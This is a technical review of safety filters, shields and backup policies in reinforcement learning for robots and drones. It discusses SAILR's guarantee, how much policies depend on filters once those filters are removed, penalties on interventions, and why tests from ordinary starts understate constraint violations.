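If a policy that triggers few interventions also commits few violations once the filter is removed, then it should learn not to trigger the filter. Wagener and colleagues built the algorithm SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement) on this idea.

For each action the policy proposes, SAILR's filter estimates the risk of executing that action and then following a backup policy, and compares it with the estimated risk of following the backup immediately. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over. Because the comparison is relative, the filter leaves the policy in control in irrecoverable states, where the backup cannot reduce the risk. A filter with an absolute risk limit would keep intervening there without any benefit.

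When the filter intervenes, the backup steers the real system to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends at that step with the rejected proposal and a penalty. The record includes none of the backup's actions. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these records.

This treatment removes the action aliasing. Coasting at 1.15 m and 2 m/s now ends the episode and incurs a penalty, while braking hard enough lets the cart keep earning reward. The policy still never experiences a collision, but it receives the penalty instead.

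#### What the guarantee covers

Let ε now be the *optimisation error*, the amount by which the policy's expected return in this modified task falls short of the best possible. With a penalty of 1, an accurate risk estimate and a threshold of zero, Wagener and colleagues prove that

filter-off risk ≤ backup policy's risk + ε.

The risk is the probability of a violation, weighted so that later violations count for less. The proof has two parts. First, consider a policy that triggers the filter with probability p. Replacing its rejected proposals with allowed ones would remove the penalties and lose no other reward, so the policy's return is at least p below the best possible. A policy with optimisation error ε therefore triggers the filter with probability at most ε. Second, no action that the filter allows is riskier than the backup's, so by the performance-difference lemma the filtered policy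 is at least as safe as the backup. By the coupling bound, the policy's risk without the filter is therefore at most the backup's risk plus ε.

If the backup's risk is 1% and ε is 0.02, the filter-off risk is at most 3%. But an ε this small is hard to achieve. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, which the experiments used, returns can reach 100, so the policy must come within 0.02% of the maximum return. Measuring ε is also usually impossible, because the best possible return is unknown.

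The general theorem also adds a term for the threshold, η/(1 − γ), and a similar one for errors in the risk estimate. One version of SAILR in the experiments had a threshold of 0.08, which makes the first term 8. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a bound this large guarantees nothing about that policy, although the theorem still gives a reason to expect the method to work.

The learned policy may also earn less reward. Under the theorem, its reward can fall short of a better policy's in proportion to how often the filter would have overridden that better policy, so a cautious backup can make the learned policy cautious too.

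The guarantee holds only from the start distribution, which Wagener and colleagues write as d₀. They require the backup to be safe from d₀ rather than from every state, which makes a suitable backup easier to find. Suppose every episode starts at 5 m and 1 m/s, and the best policy slows down early. It never reaches 1.05 m at 2 m/s, so its actions there don't affect its return. It can have zero optimisation error and still coast into the wall if a push or a handover from another controller puts it in that state.

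#### Experiments and a filter that taught the wrong lesson

Wagener and colleagues trained SAILR policies in two simulated tasks and tested them without the filter. They compared these policies with methods that treat safety as a constraint on the learning problem, including constrained policy optimization (CPO).

In the first task, a point-shaped robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle, but part of the circle lay outside the permitted area. The backup braked the robot to a stop. One version of SAILR used a learned risk estimate, another used an accurate model of the robot, and the third used a model with half the correct mass. All three had fewer training violations, were safer without the filter, and earned higher returns than the other methods. This result depended partly on a risk measure that rose as the robot approached the boundary. When the researchers counted only actual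 violations, only the version with the accurate model was safe in training and earned high returns afterwards.

The second task was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With a backup that planned 16 steps ahead, SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the other methods. Its policies were consistently safe without the filter and performed about as well as CPO's. Each training run with this backup took 24 hours on a 64-core server, so someone might want to use the filter only for training.

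Another, much simpler half-cheetah filter predicted the height one step ahead and ended the episode if that prediction fell outside a slightly narrowed range. Policies trained with this filter violated no constraints during training but were consistently unsafe after it was removed.

The likely reason is that the filter acted too late. SAILR's proof requires the filter to accept at least one action in every state, and Wagener and colleagues suspect that this filter did not. For example, a cart's filter might check only whether the cart will hit a wall in the next 0.1 seconds. It accepts coasting at 2 m/s when the cart is 0.35 m from the wall. At 0.15 m, it rejects every action, including full braking, and ends the episode. The policy can therefore collect its reward for speed throughout the approach and receive a single penalty at the end. The cart never touches the wall during training but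 hits it every time once the filter is removed.

A larger penalty can discourage this, but no fixed penalty works for all tasks. Wagener and colleagues give an example in which a path earns a reward of 1 and then leads to an unavoidable intervention on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1, the path is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while the safe alternative is worth 0. A penalty of 2 would make the safe alternative better, but discounting shrinks the penalty if the intervention comes many steps later. In the half-cheetah task, larger penalties made policies safer after the filter was removed but lowered their returns. The simple filter needed a fairly large penalty, while the planning backup seemed to need only a penalty above zero.

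### Adding a filter to a policy trained without one

The coupling argument also applies when a filter is added to a policy trained without one. The policy enters unfamiliar states once the filter starts correcting it, and it usually becomes worse at its task, while the filter keeps it safe.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real robot arm. They used two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path in every test. The models' ordinary training demonstrations included obstacles, but none blocked the arm's path. The researchers also collected avoidance demonstrations, in which people steered the arm over or around a blocking obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the arm completed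 the task, whether or not it hit the obstacle.

| Model and task | Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | Ordinary demonstrations, filter on | Avoidance demonstrations, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter and in none with it, but completion fell in three of the four cases when the filter was on. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to corrections that pushed the arm into states its demonstrations did not cover. Broader demonstrations raised completion without any increase in their number, which supports this explanation. Even varied paths recorded with no blocking obstacle raised completion to between 65% and 75% with the filter on.

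Policies trained on broader data still needed the filter. When the researchers switched it off for the sponge task, the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of trials, and the one trained on avoidance demonstrations in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

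## How much safety remains when the filter is switched off

Switching the filter off can reduce a policy's performance slightly or severely. One simulated robot reached its goal in 98.8% of tests with its filter on and 38.7% with it off. Another, trained with a different filter, dropped from 99.7% to 95.1%. The size of the drop seems to depend largely on whether training encouraged the policy to propose safe actions itself.

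The main evidence comes from five studies. Yang and colleagues, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, and Hamilton and colleagues all tested fully trained policies with the filter on and with it off. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, did the same with a simulated four-legged robot. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, switched the shield off partway through training and let the agents keep learning.

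| Study | Task and algorithm | Test starts | Test size | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Point robot among obstacles, PPO | Random safe positions | 1,000 random layouts | Goal reached |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Quadrotor on a figure-eight path, PPO | 100 states that the filter could certify | Five training runs, 100 flights each | Return, at most 250 |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Pendulum balancing and spacecraft docking, PPO and SAC | Pendulum near upright; spacecraft at rest, 100–150 m from target | Ten training runs, 100 episodes each | Success, return, steps in violation |
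| Cinun and Hu | Four-legged robot among obstacles, SAC | Start and goal areas of the five training maps | Several random seeds on every map | Success, timeouts, failures |
| Carr and colleagues | Six grid tasks with limited sensing, REINFORCE | Each task's usual start | 5,000 episodes | Episodes with a violation |

Hamilton and colleagues criticised earlier studies for giving safe-learning agents easier starts, and gave every agent the same starts and the same rules for ending an episode. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested every policy from the same 100 states, but used safe resets only when training the filtered policies. Some of their advantage over ordinary policies may therefore come from easier training starts. This does not affect a comparison of the same policy with and without its filter.

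### Filters and safety rewards, separately and together

Yang and colleagues trained their robot in four ways: with a barrier filter, with a safety reward, with both, and with neither. The safety reward is a penalty with two parts. One grows with how much a proposed action violates the filter's condition, and the other with the distance between the proposed action and the filter's corrected action. Calculating them doesn't require executing the corrected action, so the reward also works when no filter is active.

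Hamilton and colleagues tried the same four combinations. In their docking task, a spacecraft had to come within 20 m of another at less than 0.2 m/s, while obeying a speed limit that fell as it got closer. Their safety reward deducted 0.001 for each step on which the filter intervened and at least 0.1 for each step over the limit.

The table gives results with the filter off. The docking columns are for PPO agents on a two-dimensional docking task. Their filter checked the state against a precomputed safe set and switched to a backup policy when necessary.

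| Training | Robot reached goal | Spacecraft docked | Steps over speed limit, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.4% | 47.4% | 132 |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 83.2% | 155 |
| Safety reward only | 91.9% | 68.3% | 1.1 |
| Both | 92.7% | 89.2% | 1.2 |

The robot trained with the filter alone did 12.7 percentage points worse than the one given ordinary training. The ordinary robot at least hit obstacles during training and lost reward for it, although the penalty was small. A collision took away 1 point, while one step of full-speed progress towards the goal earned 20.

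The safety reward accounts for nearly all the improvement. Adding the filter to it raised the robot's success rate by only 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 tests. In a version with random disturbances to the robot's velocity, the difference was 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%), so the filter may help there. But Yang and colleagues report only one figure for each method, with no spread across training runs, so a difference of that size could still be due to chance. The filter's benefits were clearer during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

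With the filter on, the policy that trained with both succeeded in 99.0% of tests. Removing the filter raised the share of unsuccessful runs about sevenfold, from 1.0% to 7.3%. A run also counts as unsuccessful if the robot runs out of time, so these figures are not quite collision rates.

The docking results show that agents can usually complete a task while often breaking safety limits. The filter-only agents docked in 85.3% of tests with the filter and 83.2% without it, but without it they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. They had learned to fly too fast most of the way and slow down at the end.

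Yang and colleagues also deployed policies trained with the combined method on a real humanoid robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high on which an ordinary policy stumbled. They do not report how many attempts they made, so the failure rate is unknown.

### How large a penalty it takes

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues deducted a penalty of α times the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. They varied α and kept the rest of the training the same. The table gives average returns and their spread.

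| Penalty weight α | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

Perfect tracking earns 1 point per step, at 50 steps per second. A drone would therefore earn a return of 11.2 by following its path perfectly for about 0.2 seconds of a five-second flight and then losing the path completely.

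At a weight of 10, the average return is the same with and without the filter, but the spread is much larger without it. If about one flight in twenty earned almost nothing, that would be enough to produce such a spread, so the equal averages don't rule out a failure rate that would matter a great deal on a real drone.

Return is also a poor measure of whether the drone stayed within its limits, since the drone could get a higher return by following the path out of the permitted area. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty had an average return of 222.1 without the filter and 200.2 with it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counted violations separately and found that every type of policy committed some once the filter was off, although heavier penalties reduced the number.

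In theory, any positive penalty weight should be enough, because a policy that proposes the filter's corrected actions itself gets the same result without the penalty, but weights of 0.1 and 1 were far too small in the experiment.

Exploration noise is one possible reason. Take the earlier example of the cart that must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more and explores with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and suppose that each extra 1 m/s² of braking costs 1 point of reward. If we look at this step alone, we can calculate the average proposal that earns the most:

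- With a penalty weight of 0.1, it is about 0.6 m/s², half of what the filter requires.
- With a weight of 1, it is about 1.15 m/s², just short of the requirement.
- With a weight of 10, it is about 1.7 m/s², safely above it.

When the penalty is small, the policy can get a higher return by making its average proposal unsafe, because the filter then absorbs the noise. A large penalty makes the policy keep a safety margin instead. These weights are not comparable with the drone's because the rewards and actions have different scales, but the same trade-off could explain why the drone's policies changed sharply between weights of 1 and 10.

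### The case for leaving the filter on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude from these results that the filter should stay on. In the simulated tests, none of their policies violated a constraint with the filter on, but all of them did with it off. Removing the filter also didn't raise the average return of any policy trained with it. They consider dependence on the filter harmless in their setting because they assume it will always be there.

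This is a good argument against removing a working filter from this drone, but it does not help someone whose robot cannot run the filter in time or measure its state well enough. A designer who expects to keep the filter would pick a penalty weight of 1, which gives the best filtered return, but the resulting policy would lose its path almost at once if the filter failed. A weight of 10 lowers the filtered return by 1.6% and gives a policy that usually keeps flying without the filter. That seems a worthwhile trade, although the drone would still break some constraints.

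### How dependence varied across 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly without the filter. They trained 880 agents in 88 configurations and found that some became dependent. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, and less likely if the agent received a penalty for interventions.

For PPO with a filter that simulates its backup policy, the effect of removing the filter depended on the task. Pendulum agents that stored their own proposed actions balanced in every test, with or without the filter, which never intervened when it was on. In two-dimensional docking, switching the filter off lowered success from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty and from 73% to 46% for agents trained with one. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 89% of tests with the filter and 92%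 without it.

Storing the executed action instead of the one the policy proposed made PPO fail even on the pendulum. With the filter on, these agents lasted the full 200 steps but needed about 28 interventions. With it off, episodes averaged only 65 steps before ending in a violation or at the time limit.

The SAC results are harder to interpret because SAC agents rarely docked at all, so their success rate could hardly fall. This weakens the comparison between the two algorithms.

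Hamilton and colleagues also argue that dependence arises partly by chance, because some agents in a configuration developed it and others did not. They cite the large standard deviations as evidence. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average, so a success rate of 34% always gives 0.47. The figure would be the same whether about a third of the agents always docked or every agent docked about a third of the time. Separate results for each agent could settle this, and training runs do vary enough to make the claim plausible.

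#### A leak in some of the filters

The recorded returns suggest that several filters did not enforce the speed limit. The two-dimensional agents trained with the precomputed-set filter and no penalty averaged −22.5 with that filter *on*. Failing to dock subtracts 1 point, drifting out of bounds subtracts little more, and the interventions subtracted about 0.2. Nearly all the remaining loss must have come from speeding, which subtracts at least 0.1 points per step.

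The filter failed to hold agents to the limit in three of the four combinations of switching filter and docking task. In those three, agents trained with the penalties broke the limit on only about one step per episode once the filter was off. In the fourth, the filter held agents to the limit, and the penalised agents broke it on 148 steps per episode without the filter.

The agents may have learned more from a filter that sometimes let them speed than from one that reliably stopped them. When an agent sped during training, it lost at least 0.1 points per step and learned to slow down. When the filter prevented speeding, the agent lost only 0.001 points per intervention, so 200 interventions would subtract just 0.2 points, compared with the 1 point it earned for docking.

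Four combinations are too few to establish this. Barrier filters did not follow the same pattern in two dimensions, where penalised agents remained dependent on the filter even though it seems to have let some violations through. Hamilton and colleagues instead attribute the good results of switching filters to the agent exploring more for itself, because these filters intervene only at the last moment. They left testing the effect of the penalty's size for later work, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the filter type from that of the penalties the agents actually received.

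### Filters that look ahead

Cinun and Hu's filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop without hitting anything over the next four seconds. They compared it with a current-state filter, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle but does not check whether it can stop. Such a filter might let the cart travel at 2 m/s when it is 0.5 m from the wall, even though it needs 1 m to stop.

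The failure rate counts collisions, falls and contact with the boundary wall. Switching off the look-ahead filter raised it from 0.3% to 4.9%, and switching off the current-state filter raised it from 8.0% to 20.7%. Success rates fell from 99.7% to 95.1% and from 90.1% to 76.6%, respectively.

Cinun and Hu interpret the 95.1% success rate without the filter as a sign that training taught the robot to leave itself room to stop. Such a margin would also make small errors less dangerous after the filter is removed. The robot took wider detours around obstacles in example runs on new maps, but the filter was on in those runs. The table of filter-off results doesn't include a robot trained without any filter, so it doesn't show how much of the success rate came from filtering during training.

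They also tested the method of Yang and colleagues on their robot, where it failed 9.3% of the time with the filter and 9.8% without it. That gap is much smaller than the look-ahead method's, but without the filter, the Yang policy failed twice as often as the look-ahead policy. A small gap may just mean that the filter was doing little, so the filter-off failure rates are a better basis for choosing a policy to run without a filter.

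### Gradients through the filter

Cinun and Hu train with SAC, and their critic evaluates executed actions. To update the actor, the algorithm must compute how a change in the proposed action would change the executed action, which it does by differentiating through the filter.

When the filter is active, the exact derivative is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. Cinun and Hu tried an alternative update that treats this part of the calculation as if the filter had changed nothing. Suppose the cart proposes braking at 0.8 m/s² and the filter executes 1.2. If the reward favours speed, the critic's slope at 1.2 points towards gentler braking. The inaccurate update lowers the proposal to 0.7, then 0.6, and so on, even though the filter still executes 1.2. With the exact derivative, the proposal stays at 0.8, which is still unsafe but does not drift further from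 the safe set.

On the map least like the training maps, the success rate was 61.4% with the exact derivative and 6.2% with the inaccurate one. Markgraf and colleagues had found that differentiating through a filter was less reliable than treating the filter as part of the environment. The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposed actions. Cinun and Hu's critic evaluated executed actions in both versions, and only the accuracy of the derivative changed.

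This experiment isolates the gradient's effect well, but only with the filter on. No result shows whether the exact derivative makes the policy safer without the filter.

The same applies to Cinun and Hu's penalty on corrections. Removing the penalty raised success with the filter on from 61.4% to 76.2% on the most unfamiliar map and from 88.6% to 94.4% on the middle one, but lowered it from 98.8% to 95.6% on the map most like those in training. The penalty may also have been a weak signal. Two proposals that lead to the same executed action can incur different penalties, but a critic given only the executed action cannot distinguish them. Cinun and Hu acknowledge this limitation. PPO avoids this problem when it stores the proposal, which might explain why penalties worked so well for Yang and colleagues and, at high weights, for Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues.

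#### No filter-off results on new maps

Cinun and Hu ran all their filter-off tests on the training maps. They report results only with the filter on for three unfamiliar simulated maps and two real ones. The success rates on the simulated maps were 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4%, with 500 episodes on each map. On the real maps, the robot succeeded 73.3% and 76.7% of the time, with 30 trials on each.

The 95.1% may not carry over to new maps. Robots trained with ordinary SAC and no filter also reached 90% success during training, but only 34.2%, 20.8% and 17.4% on the new simulated maps. The look-ahead policy may generalise much better without its filter, but no one has tested this. Even with the filter on, it failed in 38.6% of episodes on the hardest map. The filter's guarantee covers a simplified, continuously updated model of the robot, while the actual filter updated ten times per second and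 could not account for falls or obstacles that the sensor missed.

### Phasing the filter out

Carr and colleagues removed the shield during training instead of at the end. Their agents crossed partially observable grids with traps or moving robots. A shield masked every action that could lead to a dead end or a forbidden state. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm that makes actions more likely if the episodes containing them went well.

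After 1,000 episodes, the researchers switched the shield off either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0. Whenever it was inactive, the agent could choose a forbidden action and receive the penalty. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
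|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Sudden removal causes trouble partly because masking may leave some forbidden actions with high scores, and the agent then has to learn to avoid all of them at once. In tasks where rewards are rare, a run of early failures may also undo what it learned about reaching the goal. With gradual removal, the agent makes a few such mistakes at a time while most of its episodes still go well.

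A low violation count could also come from an agent that never attempts the task. One unshielded agent learned to wait in a corner where the patrolling robots could not reach it. Agents whose shield was removed gradually earned about as much reward as agents whose shield stayed on, so they do not seem to have avoided the task.

The agents kept learning after the filter was removed, so these numbers do not measure how safe a policy is immediately after removal. Gradual removal also gave the agents more episodes with at least partial shielding than sudden removal did, which by itself would reduce violations during learning and may have improved the final policy. A fairer test of abruptness would give another group the same total amount of shielding and then remove it suddenly.

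Removing the filter gradually also requires real violations. An average of 27 violations is negligible in a simulator but could be unacceptable on a physical machine. Carr and colleagues suggest switching off a shield when it is overly cautious and some violations would be unfortunate but not safety-critical. They add that a policy without a shield may be easier to verify formally.

### Unfamiliar states or unseen consequences

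None of the five studies recorded where the filter-off failures began. A researcher could log the first proposed action that the missing filter would have changed, and check whether training had included similar states. If training had included them, the policy probably failed because its training data didn't show the consequences of its proposals. Otherwise, the unfamiliar state itself may have caused the failure.

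The task used by Yang and colleagues comes closest to separating the two explanations. Their robot sets its velocity directly and has no momentum, so it can stop at once, and every position clear of the obstacles is viable. The barrier filter lets the robot move almost up to an obstacle. The filter-only policy had therefore probably spent plenty of time near obstacles, so missing consequences are the more likely reason for its drop to 38.7%.

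The cause of the drone's failures is less clear. At a low penalty weight, an unsafe proposal in a familiar state may have started a failure, but the drone then had to recover from speeds and angles that the filter had kept out of its training. A correction penalty can improve proposals only in the states where training applies it.

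## Why tests from ordinary starts can understate violations

From a nominal start, a policy usually violates a constraint only after it comes close to the boundary and then fails to recover. A policy that recovers poorly can therefore have a low violation rate over many tests if it rarely comes close.

### Reaching the boundary and failing there

Let N be a set of near-boundary states. For the cart, N could contain every viable state with a safety margin h = d − v²/4 below 0.3 m. If the cart has to pass through N before it can hit the wall, then

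filter-off violation rate = P(reach N) × P(violation after reaching N).

N must be wide enough that the cart cannot jump across it in one time step, and an episode that starts inside N counts as reaching it.

Suppose that without its filter, a cart policy reaches N in 1% of nominal episodes and hits the wall in 60% of those, for a violation rate of 0.6%. The chance that 100 nominal episodes contain no collision is 0.994^100, or about 55%. In about 37% of all 100-episode tests (0.99^100), the cart never enters N, so the tester learns nothing about how it behaves there.

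Now suppose the tester records many states in which the cart first enters N and starts 100 new episodes from a random selection of them. About 60 will end in a collision, provided each new episode restores the full state and runs for the time the original episode had left. Observing 100 entries from nominal starts would take about 10,000 episodes.

The tester can collect the entry states while the filter is on. If N includes every state in which the filter would intervene, then by the coupling argument, runs with and without the filter enter N equally often and in the same states. The tester needs to run the policy without its filter only to estimate the second factor, and can do so in a simulator.

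### What a clean test rules out

If a policy's true violation rate is r, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − r)^n. The usual 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean episodes | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A policy can complete 100 episodes without a violation even if its true violation rate is one in 33. The cart policy's true collision rate is 0.6%, so a tester would need about 500 nominal episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

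Most of the filter-off failures in the earlier studies were too common to miss. Yang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 7.3% in 1,000 layouts, with a sampling error of about ±1.6 percentage points. But if better training reduced the true rate to 0.1%, a test of 1,000 layouts would show no failures 37% of the time.

The bound also assumes that all the episodes test the same policy, so 100 episodes on each of five policies can't be counted as 500 tests of one policy. For a conclusion about the training method, each trained policy counts as a single trial. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained five policies per setting, and Hamilton and colleagues trained ten. If all five policies turned out to be safe, the method could still produce an unsafe one in up to 45% of training runs. If all ten did, it could still do so in up to 26%. This matters if dependence on the filter is partly due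 to chance, as Hamilton and colleagues believe.

### Where benchmark episodes begin

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Its source file *engine.py* sets the default arena to 4 m square and gives the robot and every object a *keep-out radius*. At the start of each episode, the program redraws their positions until the centres of any two are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii.

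The robot and each hazard, a circular area the robot must not enter, both have a keep-out radius of 0.4 m. The hazard itself has a radius of 0.3 m, so the robot's centre starts at least 0.5 m outside any hazard. The default settings for pillars give the same distance. The program then calculates the safety cost of the starting layout and stops with an error if it isn't zero.

Individual tasks can change these radii, but the program sets only a random position and heading for the robot, so it starts at rest. A robot standing still half a metre from a hazard is far from the edge of the viable set.

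*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) succeeds and extends Safety Gym. It still places objects by keep-out radius, and the robot's default radius is still 0.4 m, according to the *BaseAgent* page. The documentation suggests giving an object a keep-out radius equal to its actual radius, which would put the robot's centre at least 0.4 m from the object's edge. One task, Run, does start the robot at a set speed in a random direction.

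A policy that ignores safety can still commit many violations from comfortable starts. A Safety Gym episode lasts up to 1,000 steps by default, and a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one. On the harder level of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, which has ten hazards and ten fragile vases, a simple robot called Point had an average cost of 159 per episode after training with ordinary PPO. The choice of starts matters more for a policy that has learned to avoid hazards, because few of its episodes then test what it does beside one.

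The layout of the task matters too. Oh and colleagues used a version of Goal in which the robot starts well away from the pillars and the goal, and they note that the shortest path often misses every obstacle even without the filter. In their Circle task, the reward for speed pushes the robot towards the walls. They found that filtering sped up learning much more on Circle than on Goal, which suggests that the filter had less to correct on Goal.

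Safety-Gymnasium's usual score is also hard to convert into a violation rate. Ji and colleagues report the average cost per episode and accept averages up to 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, an average of 25 could mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode or 250 in one episode out of ten. Their results come from ten evaluation rounds over several random seeds. Even if a policy had no violations in ten episodes, its true violation rate could be as high as 26%.

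Another benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), simulates drones and a cart that balances a pole, and lets researchers draw the initial state from any distribution they specify. Two studies that use it can therefore test quite different starts. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used it for their 100 filter-certified starts, which may include drones already moving fast. On a real drone, they flew each policy five times from the same point with the filter on.

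Random initial states can all be easy. Yuan and colleagues list them as a feature of all four safety benchmarks they compare. Hamilton and colleagues start their pendulum up to 0.8 radians from upright, where the limit is 1 radian. The motor is strong enough that a pole at 0.8 radians could be falling outwards more than three times as fast as in any of their starts and still be saved.

### When the measured rate does not carry over

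Running more nominal episodes reduces sampling error, but the measured violation rate still applies only to the starts, disturbances and episode length used in the test. Even if a million episodes confirmed the cart's 0.6% rate, its rate in use could be higher.

If only the starts change, and no start is more than *c* times as likely in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most *c* times the nominal rate. With c = 10, it is at most 6%. But if the cart can start at 1.05 m and 2 m/s in use and never does in the test, there is no such *c*. If 5% of the starts in use lie outside the tested range, they could raise the violation rate by as much as five percentage points, however many nominal episodes had no violations.

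Disturbances can take a policy from a tested start to an untested state. A cart that is 1.05 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s has almost twice the distance it needs to stop. If a bump raises its speed to 2 m/s, it has only 5 cm to spare. A test without bumps would not include this state, and Safety Gym adds no noise to the robot's actions by default.

Training against one disturbance may not help much with another. Yuan and colleagues tested a pole-balancing policy trained against an opponent that disturbed its actions. The policy balanced well with random noise in its actions but less well with a pole of a different length. They measured how well it balanced rather than how often it violated a constraint, but a policy that balances less well seems more likely to drift towards its limits.

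Safe-control-gym can simulate several such problems, including noise or sudden jolts in the actions and measurements, and outside forces such as wind. These broaden a test, but the results still depend on which disturbances the tester chose.

Risk also accumulates over time. If the risk of a violation stays at 0.6% per episode, the chance of at least one is 45% over 100 episodes and 95% over 500. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used simulated flights of five seconds. A hundred such flights without a violation would total just over eight minutes, and would still be compatible with a rate of about one violation every three minutes.

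Even this calculation may be too favourable. Each test episode begins with a reset to a state the tester chose, whereas a machine in service continues from whatever state it is in. An error that grows slowly may not become dangerous within a five-second episode.

### Avoidance and recovery

A policy can lower its nominal violation rate while getting worse at recovering. The table compares three invented policies. Its last column assumes that bumps and other disturbances bring 20% of episodes into N under each policy, and that they don't change the policy's chance of recovering from N.

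| Policy | Reaches N | Violates after reaching N | Nominal violation rate | Violation rate with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 60% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Better at avoiding N | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Better at recovering | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The policy that avoids N has the best nominal score by far, but it hits the wall every time it enters N. With disturbances, it has the worst violation rate of the three.

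Training from nominal starts can easily produce such a policy. If the cart reaches N in 1% of episodes, 10,000 training episodes contain about 100 chances to learn what to do there; at 0.1%, they contain about ten. As the policy gets better at avoiding N, it therefore gets less data for learning to recover, and further training on other states may erase what the network had learned about N. A penalty on the filter's corrections does not prevent this, because the policy can avoid the penalty by braking early on every approach, without learning to brake hard at the last moment.

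Some of Ji and colleagues' results are extreme cases of low cost with little activity. On the harder level of Goal, a four-legged robot trained with ordinary PPO earned an average reward of 42 and had a cost of 123. Seven of the eight algorithms that try to limit cost reduced it to zero, but none of the seven earned a reward above 0.09. A goal is normally worth about 1 point, so these robots almost never reached one, and their zero cost is little evidence that they could steer around a hazard.

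One could object that avoidance is itself a form of learned safety, and perhaps the most important one. A good driver rarely skids, and we don't usually ask whether they could control a skid at high speed. Similarly, a policy's violation rate cannot exceed its chance of reaching N, so if that chance is low enough in actual use, it doesn't matter how badly the policy would behave there.

This reply is good when the test matches the conditions of use. The machine must start from the tested distribution and meet the same disturbances, and the test must cover as much running time as the safety claim. It must also be impossible for anyone else to put the machine into N. A spacecraft that always begins its approach at rest from 100 to 150 m away, as in Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, might nearly meet these requirements. A warehouse cart would not if workers could push it, or drive it by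 hand and return control to the policy at any moment.

The reply also applies to some failures of the filter itself. Suppose the filter is normally on but breaks down at a random moment. If the policy reaches N in only 1% of equally long episodes, it spends at most 1% of its time there, so it will rarely be in N when the filter breaks down.

But filters may be unavailable more often when the system is near its limits. A predictive filter has to find a safe plan before it can act, and this is hardest when few safe actions remain. The F-16's collision avoidance system must not act during landing, when the aircraft is deliberately close to the ground. The policy may then have to take over in the states it has learned to avoid.

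## Testing from states near the boundary

A tester may need thousands of episodes from ordinary starting states to see how a cart behaves close to the wall. In a simulator, the tester can instead start each episode there. The tester then has to choose the starting states, remove any from which every policy would fail, and avoid treating the resulting failure rate as the rate in normal use.

### Building the start set

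With a barrier function, the tester can pick a safety margin and solve for a state that has it. For the cart, *h* = *d* − *v*²/4, so a speed *v* and a margin *h* fix the distance at *d* = *h* + *v*²/4. For a margin of 0.05 m, *d* is 1.05 m at 2 m/s and 0.30 m at 1 m/s. The tester divides the margins into bands and draws the same number of starting states from each. When a state has too many variables to solve for, the tester can draw states at random, compute *h* for each, and continue until every band is full.

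The same margin leaves less time to act at higher speeds. A coasting cart uses up a 0.05 m margin in 0.025 seconds at 2 m/s but in 0.1 seconds at 0.5 m/s. Bands based on h/v, the time left before full braking must begin, may therefore be more useful than bands in metres.

Many systems have no formula for *h*. A *reachability value* can be used instead, defined as the smallest clearance the system would have from now on under the best possible control. For a viable cart, this equals *h*, the distance from the wall at which the cart stops under full braking. If the best control is unknown, the tester can run a backup policy from the state and record its smallest clearance, which never exceeds the true value. Some of the filters that Hamilton and colleagues tested define their safe set as the states from which a simulated backup run breaks no constraint. Simulating the run takes more computation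 than evaluating a formula, but nobody has to derive the set in advance.

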